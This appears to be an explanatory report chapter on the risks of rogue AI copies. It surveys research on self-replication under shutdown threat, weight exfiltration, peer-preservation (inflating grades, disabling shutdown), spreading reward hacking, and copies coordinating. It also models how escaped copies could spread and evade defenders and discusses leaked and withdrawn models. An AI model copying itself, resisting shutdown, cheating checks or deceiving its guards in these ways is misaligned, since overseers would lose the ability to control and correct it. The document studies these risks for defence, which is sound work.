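All of these models were following instructions to copy something. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) instead gave 21 AI agents ordinary work that might lead them to make copies. In one task, an agent had to keep an online service fast as requests increased. It could add instances of its own service to share the load, and the researchers recorded whether it added more than it needed. In another task, an automatic process kept removing instances, and the agent had to keep the service available.

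Each agent did each task ten times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled copying, but the results for individual models varied greatly between the tasks:

| Model | Trials with too many copies, rising load | Trials with too many copies, instances being removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
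| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 0% | 0% |

In the first task, Qwen seemed dangerous and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed safe, but the second task suggested the reverse. A low score in one situation is therefore weak evidence about how a model would act in another.

These agents were also probably not trying to survive. Their instructions were to keep a service running, and a human administrator would normally add instances if some disappeared. Many agents added too many instances, which wastes resources and could disrupt other services. But the new instances ran on the same managed group of servers, where the owner could delete them, and the weights of closed models such as Claude never left their companies' data centres.

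Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a threat would make agents break a rule. They repeated the first task but forbade the agents to use any of the servers' resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two trials out of ten, down from nine. When the researchers also warned that agents that failed would be shut down and replaced, it made copies in three. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that survival pressure can override restrictions, but a difference of one trial in ten could easily be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies with or without the threat.

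*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that mainly tested how agents respond to the threat of termination. Adding instances in the usual place no longer helped, because the same process would remove them, so an agent had to set up its service separately. Liu and colleagues found that agents were much better at making copies than at choosing a response that worked. The number of copies is a poor measure of the danger, because an agent that moves straight to a safer place makes fewer copies but is harder to stop than one that keeps adding copies where they will be deleted.

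Pan and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B a notice that a new version would replace it, and asked it to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing work during the upgrade. The model copied itself to another server, although nobody had asked it to. This happened in a single trial, and the instruction to preserve ongoing work gave the model a reason to make the copy. The example is still worrying because people often give AI agents similar instructions, and an agent could evade a shutdown by taking them too literally.

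Under stronger pressure, AI systems can make more deliberate attempts to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model later had a chance to copy its own weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes three instances of one Claude model that had conflicting instructions for the same software project. Some used self-replicating malware, a program separate from the AI, against the others.

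Without such pressure, the evidence is more reassuring. The AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. But tests can miss rare attempts. If a tester saw none in 3,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 attempts a day for a company running a million daily sessions. Attempts may also become more common as companies train agents to pursue longer tasks, since an agent can't finish a task if it is shut down.

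The AI Security Institute has since seen agents go beyond their instructions in other ways. Its *Incident Report* describes a routine cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The testers had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. AI companies have also found agents acting without permission on the companies' own systems.

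### How far could the copies spread?

Suppose that an AI does try to spread, and that every copy makes another copy each hour. One copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours and 10,000 after about 13 hours. The times that Air and colleagues measured make an hour per copy seem realistic, but this sum assumes that every attempt succeeds. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and only some succeed, the total grows more slowly:

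| Attempts that succeed | Time for the number to double | Time to reach 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 hour | 13 hours |
| 81% | 1.2 hours | 16 hours |
| 33% | 2.4 hours | 32 hours |
| 6% | 12 hours | 6.6 days |

Even a 6% success rate would produce 10,000 copies within a week if there were always more suitable machines to attack, but in practice they would run out. When copies occupy half of the usable machines, half of the attempts to find a new one are wasted, and growth falls to half its original rate.

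Let K be the number of usable machines, D the time the copies would take to double if machines were unlimited, and H the time defenders take to remove half of the existing copies. If machines become usable again after defenders clean them, the number of copies settles at K × (1 − D/H), where new copies appear as fast as defenders remove old ones. If H is shorter than D, the copies die out.

With 1,000 usable machines, the formula gives these totals:

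| Time to double | Half removed every 10 days | Half removed every day | Half removed every 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 996 | 958 | 500 |
| 12 hours | 950 | 500 | 0 |
| 3 days | 700 | 0 | 0 |

Once an AI copies itself much faster than defenders can remove the copies, copying even faster adds few more. If defenders remove half the copies every day, cutting the doubling time from an hour to 30 minutes raises the number of copies only from 958 to 979. Doubling the number of usable machines instead raises it to about 1,917. Developers who make capable models small enough for ordinary computers could therefore increase the danger far more than an AI could by copying itself faster.

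Cleaning machines more quickly also has little effect at first, because the AI soon takes them back. Defenders do much better if they also repair the flaw that let the AI in, since every repair permanently reduces the number of machines the AI can use. Suppose again that there are 1,000 machines and defenders remove half of the copies each day, but they now repair every machine they clean. The AI quickly occupies most of the machines, then loses about half of its copies each day. Only one or two are left after ten days, whether the copies originally doubled every hour or every two hours. If all the machines share one flaw and a software update fixes it everywhere, the AI could lose them even sooner.

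Fast copying gives the AI more time before defenders respond. Within a day it could occupy almost every usable machine, steal passwords or money, and hide stored copies of its weights that would remain after defenders repaired the machines.

If a million of the household devices that Zhou and Freeman studied were usable and the number of copies doubled every three days, the AI would need a month to reach 1,000 copies and about two months to occupy half of the devices. Manufacturers would have weeks to send out a fix, but cheap devices often receive no updates, and few people check whether a television box has been hacked. The copies would also be much weaker than those in a data centre. If each copy needed 15 boxes, a million boxes could hold only about 67,000 copies.

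The agents in *Personality self-replicators* copy only text files, so they could run on far more machines. But the company that supplies their model could cut off every copy at once if it could tell the copies apart from its customers' agents.

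## Experiments on how copies of one model act together

A million copies of an AI act as a single force only if they take the same side. According to the superorganism argument, they will, because they share values. Researchers began testing this on language models in 2025 and 2026, and they have not found that copies are generally loyal to one another. Copies are very good at making the same choice, but whether they help one another depends on the model and often on a few words in the prompt.

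### Can a model recognise its copies?

Copies that have lost contact would need some way to tell each other from other models. Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, had ten models write 2,000 short texts and then asked each model which of the ten had written each text. The models were right 10% to 11% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Only four or five models ever named themselves as the author. More than 90% of the answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. The models seemed to associate good writing with well-known models.

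Other experiments have had more success. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) lists several in which models picked out their own summaries or continuations of a text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that extra training can make models very good at recognizing their own text, but also describes tests in which models simply chose whichever answer they thought best.

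Recognising each other's writing style would not help copies much in a conflict, because anyone who has the weights can run a genuine copy with different instructions, and it would write just like the others. Copies could use a shared password instead, but a defender who captured a running instance might find the password in its notes.

### Making the same choice without talking

Copies of a model can sometimes coordinate without communicating, because they tend to give the same answers. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name things such as a city or a letter of the alphabet. When pairs earned a reward for giving the same answer, two copies of a model matched 72% of the time and two people 31%. When pairs earned a reward for giving different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with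 4% for people.

Hanson's two commanders failed because they sent all their troops to the same bridge. Copies would be better than people at meeting at one bridge but worse at spreading out over several. If ten escaped copies each chose a hiding place without consulting the others, about 12 of the 45 possible pairs would choose the same place at a 27% matching rate, compared with about two at the human rate. Defenders who have the model could also ask it where it would hide and search the most common answers first.

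An AI can reduce this problem by choosing at random. Ballestero and colleagues got more varied answers by telling models to write a long list and pick from it at random. An agent with a computer could also use a random number generator.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026), a similar study of more than 20 models, also found that models from the same family matched more often. Longer reasoning did not help. One model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which fails if its partner sees the list in a different order. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, telling models that they faced an identical copy made little difference, so shared habits probably explain much of the matching.

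### When helping a copy has a cost

Those tests don't measure loyalty, because both sides gain from matching. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a harder test. Suppose two players each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so two players who reason separately both defect and get 1 point each instead of 2.

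A player facing its own copy has a reason to think differently. Suppose it expects that if it cooperates, its copy will also cooperate with probability b and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b points on average. If it defects, it expects its copy to defect too, which is worth 1 point, so cooperating is better whenever b is more than one half. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

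Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine models on this game and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini defected every time, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but in none at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random.

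The models that cooperated mostly did so for selfish reasons. Their written reasoning was about getting the best score for themselves and rarely mentioned the good of both players. This behavior is far from that of a superorganism, whose members would give up their own interests for the group.

This reasoning also works less well in large groups, where Kundu and colleagues found much less cooperation. If each of the other players has an independent 95% chance of making the same choice, the chance that they all do so is 63% in a group of ten and less than 1% in a group of 100.

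Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when told that the similarity score came from coin tosses or dice. An opponent might therefore get some models to cooperate just by claiming to resemble them.

Even a true statement that the other players are copies can have unpredictable effects. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models received 10 points a round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which grew by 60% before the players divided it equally. Telling a model that it was playing against itself changed its contribution by up to about four points. In the first experiment, three of the four models generally gave less when told this if they were instructed to serve the common good, and more if they were instructed to be selfish. Rewording the instructions made most of the effects smaller and reversed some of them. When four real copies of Claude Sonnet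 4 played together with instructions to serve the common good, they gave up to 2.5 points more if they knew the others were copies.

In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) let models choose whether to survive. Agents in their simulation earned credits by working and spent them on their own upkeep, and an agent that ran out shut down permanently. GPT Sol 5.6 often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to an agent that the researchers called its "continuation". It would also let the continuation shut down to gain 100 credits for itself. It acted as if only the pair's total credits mattered, which is close to how Shulman expected members of a superorganism to behave.

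But when the researchers changed only the word "continuation" to "fork" in the description, GPT Sol 5.6 almost never sacrificed itself. Claude Fable 5.1 sacrificed itself for nearly any agent, copy or not, so its behaviour was not loyalty to copies either. It began to favour copies only after the researchers said they would repeat the evaluation many times and average the results. The same statement made GPT Sol 5.6 and a third model, GLM 5.3, more selfish. Perrault and Wilder warn that today's models have no settled attitudes on these questions, though they expect later models to have them.

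### Favouring relatives

Some models do treat their own family better in more realistic work. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) examined, for example, whether an agent would give up its place in a queue for computing time or comfort another agent after an abusive review. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own families, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards other Groks. The average gap was at most 13 percentage points.

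Agents may be influenced more by how they have seen their group behave than by a shared name. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that a group label had little effect once agents had to give something up to favour their group. Agents favoured their group mainly after seeing its members favour one another. When they saw members favour the other side, all fifteen models favoured the other side too. Similarly, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models went along with a majority 13.3% of the time by default and 16.4% when the majority belonged to their own family, a difference that could be due to chance.

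An escaped AI might therefore have to build loyalty among its copies by showing them a record of mutual help. Defenders who could alter that record might be able to turn the copies against one another.

### Protecting other models from shutdown

A company hunting an escaped AI might use other instances of the same model, so it needs to know whether they would protect their target. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave agents tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown. In one, the agent graded the other AI's work, and a low grade would get that AI shut down. In another, the agent had to delete files from a server that also held the other AI's weights. All eight models tested sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, by raising its grade, disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying its weights elsewhere. They did so more often, in up to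 99% of trials, if the other AI had been cooperative in the past.

The agents protected other AIs in general, so this was not loyalty to copies. It may not be loyalty to AI either. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, found the same pattern in most scenarios, but the four models it tested with human colleagues protected a person facing dismissal about as much as an AI facing shutdown. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect others more often and GPT-5.2 less often.

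Researchers also disagree about how much such behaviour depends on the prompt. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that self-preserving behaviour almost disappeared once the prompt no longer stressed how important the model's goal was. Song, whose team ran the peer-preservation experiments, replied that the team's prompts did not contain such language.

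The motive may not matter to the company, because a guard that dislikes shutting down anyone could let an escaped AI get away just as easily as one that is loyal to its copies.

### How cheating spread through teams of copies

Copies can also start behaving alike without trying to help one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Most were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code just to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

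When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents who saw that the automatic checker had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid had another copy of the model review the submissions, and it rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents who then saw one of these cheats in the record cheated themselves.

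To test how far cheating spreads from a single agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated in every round on Vaid's instructions. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The spread depends heavily on the task. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, while on another, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

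These results show cheating spreading among agents, with no sign of a shared plan. No agent needed its teammates to cheat or gained anything when they did. Agents cheated about as often whether or not the cheater recommended the method in a chat message (53 of 84 with the message, 54 of 84 without). Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as permission and also learn from it a method that works.

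The agents' habit of cheating was in their context, not their weights. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same session, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two. But once the checker had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a single warning.

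Groups of agents can also split over whether to cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the checker, and its fake proofs spread through a shared library. But about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to the technology site tbreak. They checked suspicious proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

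Such behaviour can also spread between models that don't share weights. In Vaid's tests, several other models copied accepted cheats. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times, but never copied it and reported the faulty test every time. A company that ran only gpt-5.6-luna could therefore have seen nearly all its copies cheat, whereas running only Opus 5.5 might have avoided the problem entirely.

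### Shared mistakes and shared weak points

Copies of a model can fail in the same way at once because they share the same weights, which is called correlated failure. Copies are the extreme case, but different models also have this problem to some extent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. This happened more often with accurate models and with models from the same developer or with the same basic design.

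Copies that make the same mistakes are less useful for checking each other's work. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 10% of tasks and a second model checks it. If the checker independently misses 10% of the mistakes, 1% of all tasks end up wrong. If it misses 60% because it would have made the same mistakes, 6% do. But Vaid's reviewer caught nearly every cheat by its own copies. A copy can catch a fault it knows is wrong, but it is much less likely to catch one that comes from a false belief they share.

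An enemy can also cause a correlated failure on purpose by experimenting on a copy, as Bostrom and Shulman warned. The attacker could try many variations of a text on a language model until one made it ignore its instructions. Kundu and colleagues note that even models from different companies are often vulnerable to similar attacks.

An attacker who has a copy of an AI can make unlimited attempts to find an attack that works. If each variation of an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, the chance that at least one of 50,000 attempts works is over 99%. An AI in the field would probably detect the attempts long before then, but the attacker can reset a captured copy after each one so that it has no memory of the earlier attempts.

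The attack may still fail on copies whose instructions, notes or software block it. If it stops 900 of 1,000 running copies and the other 100 can double their number every hour, there will be 1,000 again in less than four hours. The survivors may also warn one another, and Vaid's results suggest that even one or two warnings can change what copies do. Defenders would do best to wait until they can attack every copy at once and keep any survivors from getting more hardware.

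An escaped AI can use the same method against its pursuers. If the company's guards run on the same model as the AI, it can experiment on itself to find out how to deceive them. This is a good reason to use a different model as a guard, even a somewhat less capable one.

### What it would cost to vary the copies

Similarity helps copies most in a short conflict where they can't communicate and all need to make the same move. It hurts them more in a long conflict, because opponents have time to capture and study a copy. An AI that expects a long conflict might therefore want its copies to differ.

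Giving copies different instructions takes fewer resources than other ways of making them behave differently. Ballestero and colleagues found that models assigned different human characters agreed less often, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. But different instructions don't change the weights, so the copies still share any weakness in them. Retraining the copies could remove some weaknesses, but it takes computing power and, as Hanson warned, might change their goals. Each version would also need its own space in a server's memory.

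Using several different models has a similar effect on coordination. Suppose an AI divides its forces equally among several versions. Two copies of the same version match 72% of the time, as in Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, and two copies of different versions match 50% of the time, which is an invented figure. If no weakness affects more than one version, the trade-off looks like this:

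| Number of versions | Chance that two random copies match | Share of copies that one attack can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 100% |
| 2 | 61% | 50% |
| 4 | 56% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 10% |

Coordination falls by 11 percentage points when the number of versions rises from one to two, but by only about 3 when it rises from four to ten. The increase from four to ten still cuts the possible losses by more than half. This protection would be weaker in practice because related models share many flaws.

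Copies that can message each other don't have to guess what the others will do, so differences between them would hinder coordination much less. If their communications were cut, varied copies would have to guess, while identical copies could still count on many of them making the same choice.

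## What has happened with real copied, leaked and withdrawn systems

People have already lost control of a model's weights, ordered a widely used AI offline, and spent years trying to clear self-copying programs from other people's computers. Each case tested part of what fighting a rogue AI would involve, though none was such a fight. The outcomes depended mostly on who held the weights and who held the computers that could run them.

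### Meta's leaked model

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the models came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. CyberScoop reports that Meta approved applicants case by case and gave them the weights so that they could adapt the models to their own work. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

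The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. At two bytes per weight, which was usual at the time, all four models take up about 236 GB, which takes about half an hour to download on a gigabit line. Users soon put the models on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Meta sent takedown requests, but these can only remove files from websites, not from the computers of people who already have them.

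Three months later, two US senators complained to Meta that LLaMA was "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. By then Meta could not stop people from using it. The approved researchers had run LLaMA on their own machines from the start, so Meta had never controlled the computers it ran on. The smallest version was about 14 GB and fitted on a single good graphics card.

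LLaMA was weak by today's standards, and Meta soon stopped trying to restrict access to such models. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

### How far open weights have spread

Chinese companies now publish most of the popular open-weight models. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead. In August 2026, Alibaba announced that its Qwen models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months. Google's models had 418 million downloads in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million, according to Fortune (2026). Alibaba's figure may be too high, because TNW reported in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* that Hugging Face had counted only 2.045 billion Qwen downloads that year.

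Downloads are an imprecise measure of how many stored copies exist. Automated software often fetches the same file repeatedly, which inflates Hugging Face's count, but the count leaves out copies that people pass on privately or download from other sites, such as Alibaba's own. If only one in a thousand of the counted downloads left a lasting copy, there would still be about 2 million copies, and a search that found 99.99% of them would miss about 200.

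Many of the copies are no longer identical. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, versions that somebody has retrained, compressed or otherwise changed. It estimated that 180 to 210 more appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026, according to Constellation Research. Investigators often look for a forbidden file by its digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so they would have to recognise each derivative in some other way.

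Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that users can get round a released model's built-in safeguards, for example by retraining it. Developers can't prevent this, recall the model or cut off a user's access, because anyone with the weights can run and retrain the model without them. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw and publishes a corrected version, users can still keep the flawed one.

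A government could make it harder for new people to get a model by closing the most popular download pages. theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the model pages on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, so the government wouldn't need to close many. But it would have to act before the people it was worried about had downloaded the files.

Large models still need powerful hardware. According to it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI*, the top Chinese open models of 2026 have between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Joe Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's release, but only at the right chokepoints. The supply of advanced processors is an obvious chokepoint for the largest models, though restricting it does little to control small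 ones.

Most people who use a large open model don't own such hardware either, so they pay a company that does. An article in Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the text passing through OpenRouter in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. These customers depend on somebody else's servers, but any company with enough processors can offer the same model, so they can move to another host if one drops it.

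A government therefore has the most influence before the weights are published. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the White House left open models out of its voluntary framework for AI developers, which Chinese companies were unlikely to join anyway. China's government can stop its own companies from publishing models, and TNW reports that it has been considering limits on foreign access to the country's best ones. Such limits would keep later models in China but would not affect the copies of Qwen that are already abroad.

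### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A model whose weights stay with its developer is much easier to stop. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the result "a global kill switch" and notes that it took only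 hours. 9to5Mac reports that running sessions of Fable 5 ended with an error message and new sessions went to older models.

Anthropic could stop the models this quickly because customers had never received the weights. It also offered Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, on computers it didn't own, but it could still end access there.

The shutdown was also reversible. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.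 Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic could apply the new classifier to every user at once, which Meta could not do for people who had downloaded LLaMA.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to Rozenshtein. Anthropic replied that the bypass exposed only routine defensive work. In Anthropic's own tests, less capable models found the same flaws. These included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that an American order to Anthropic could not restrict.

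In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that the reversal shows how hard it is to sustain such a ban while similar abilities are available elsewhere. That seems right for the flaws in Amazon's report, but Anthropic also states that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model. People who needed that level of skill could not get it elsewhere. The government also got new safeguards before it lifted the ban, so the reversal isn't good evidence that it could not have kept the ban in place longer.

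This was an easier case than stopping an escaped AI would be, because Anthropic obeyed the order, the model didn't try to save itself, and there was no known copy outside the company's control. If somebody had stolen the weights in the three days after release, the order would have cut off Anthropic's customers, but the thief could have kept running the model. Withdrawing the model also took a few hours, while AI agents in the Palisade Research experiments needed only 30 to 60 minutes to set up each new copy.

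We can learn more about conflicts between people from the withdrawal. With one letter, the US government cut off every foreign customer from a leading model and, unintentionally, every American customer too. A country whose businesses and public services relied on a hosted model could lose all of that model's labour in an evening, even if the country had plenty of its own processors. It could switch to an open-weight model, which nobody could withdraw, but that model might be less capable.

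Rozenshtein writes that this was the first time a government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, and wants Congress to set standards for any future use of the power. Bove writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Fortune, 2026) that Anthropic still risks having the government turn its models off again "whenever it sees fit". In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration still had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered.

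### The dispute over distillation

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (training on the outputs of American models), according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

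How much the United States would gain by cutting off access depends on who is right. Better screening of customers might restore much of the American lead if distillation is the main reason it shrank, but would achieve little if the Chinese companies owe more to their own research. Their own work probably counts for a lot, since distillation doesn't replace pre-training, but we can't infer from this how much of the final stage of improvement came from American models. Outsiders can't easily find out by questioning the finished model, because AI-written text is all over the internet and a model can pick up another model's phrases there.

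An AI company can slow distillation by closing suspicious accounts or limiting how much each customer can request. It has no control over a finished student model, because the student's developer has both the weights and the computers to run them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish many of their models, so an ability copied from an American company's closed model may end up in weights that anyone can download.

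The US government could still punish the companies or their customers. Tech Policy Press reports that some officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. Sanctions might discourage further distillation or make American businesses stop using the models, but they would not remove any copies from computers in China.

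### Worms and botnets

Software that copies itself onto other people's machines is much older than today's AI, and defenders have long experience trying to remove it. The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. It infected millions of machines whose owners had not installed the update.

Each computer infected with the worm looked for instructions at a list of web addresses that changed every day. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses before the worm's creators could. The early versions generated 250 addresses a day. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000, so the coalition had to get help from the organisations that manage internet addresses in more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded in cutting the creators off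 from the worm.

However, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) that the worm was still on nearly a million machines six years after defenders took over the addresses, although the attackers had long since abandoned those machines. National programmes to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Estimates of the worm's peak vary widely, but if it was 8 million machines, the number infected halved only about every two years.

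Police removed the Emotet botnet much faster by using its own update system. In January 2021, forces from several countries seized the servers that controlled Emotet and used them to send infected computers around the world a program that deleted it on 25 April. But the people behind Emotet still had the software, and in November 2021 they began rebuilding the network with the help of another botnet, TrickBot.

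It would be much harder for an AI to persist on other people's computers than it was for the Conficker worm. Conficker took up less than a megabyte and ran on almost any Windows machine without the owner noticing, whereas a model like Kimi K3 needs expensive processors that few computers have. Conficker survived for years largely because nobody was looking after the machines it infected. Small models that can run on neglected household devices would be closer to Conficker in this respect.

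In other ways, an AI would be harder to deal with. Conficker could do little without instructions from its authors, so cutting them off made the remaining copies mostly harmless. A running AI doesn't need outside instructions and could continue with its plans after losing contact with its other copies. It could also look for a new flaw after defenders fixed the one it was using, whereas Conficker had to wait for its authors to write a new version. Defenders could repeat the method that worked on Emotet only if the AI's copies accepted updates through a channel that defenders could take over.

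### Drone strikes on data centres

Governments have discussed deterring each other by threatening data centres, and attackers have already hit ordinary commercial ones. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to one in Bahrain from a nearby strike. The attacks damaged buildings and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

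Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. The strikes in the Emirates disrupted two of the region's three zones at the same time. Keeping copies in different zones protects less well against attacks than against accidents, because an enemy can send drones to several zones at once.

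Amazon warned that repairs would take a long time and advised customers to back up their data and move their work to other parts of the world. A customer with a recent backup elsewhere could restart there without waiting for the repairs. Most cloud customers need only common processors, which other regions probably have free, but a large AI workforce needs thousands of advanced ones that somebody else may already be using. The strikes support both sides of the argument about sabotage, because they did serious damage at little cost to the attacker, but a customer with copies and spare computers abroad could recover.

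### Unauthorised agents inside AI companies

An AI that starts out inside its developer's own data centre doesn't need to steal weights or rent processors, because both are already there. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their private reasoning, and information about how the company used and monitored them.

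METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents working inside these companies could have started a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without any person's knowledge or permission. It concludes that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

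Even a small share of a big company's computers can run many agents. One ten-thousandth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributed to OpenAI in 2025 would be about 110 processors. That is enough for six clusters that can each run Kimi K2, and with 64 sessions per cluster, they would run almost 400 instances. If that much computing power went missing, it might look like an accounting error until somebody investigated.

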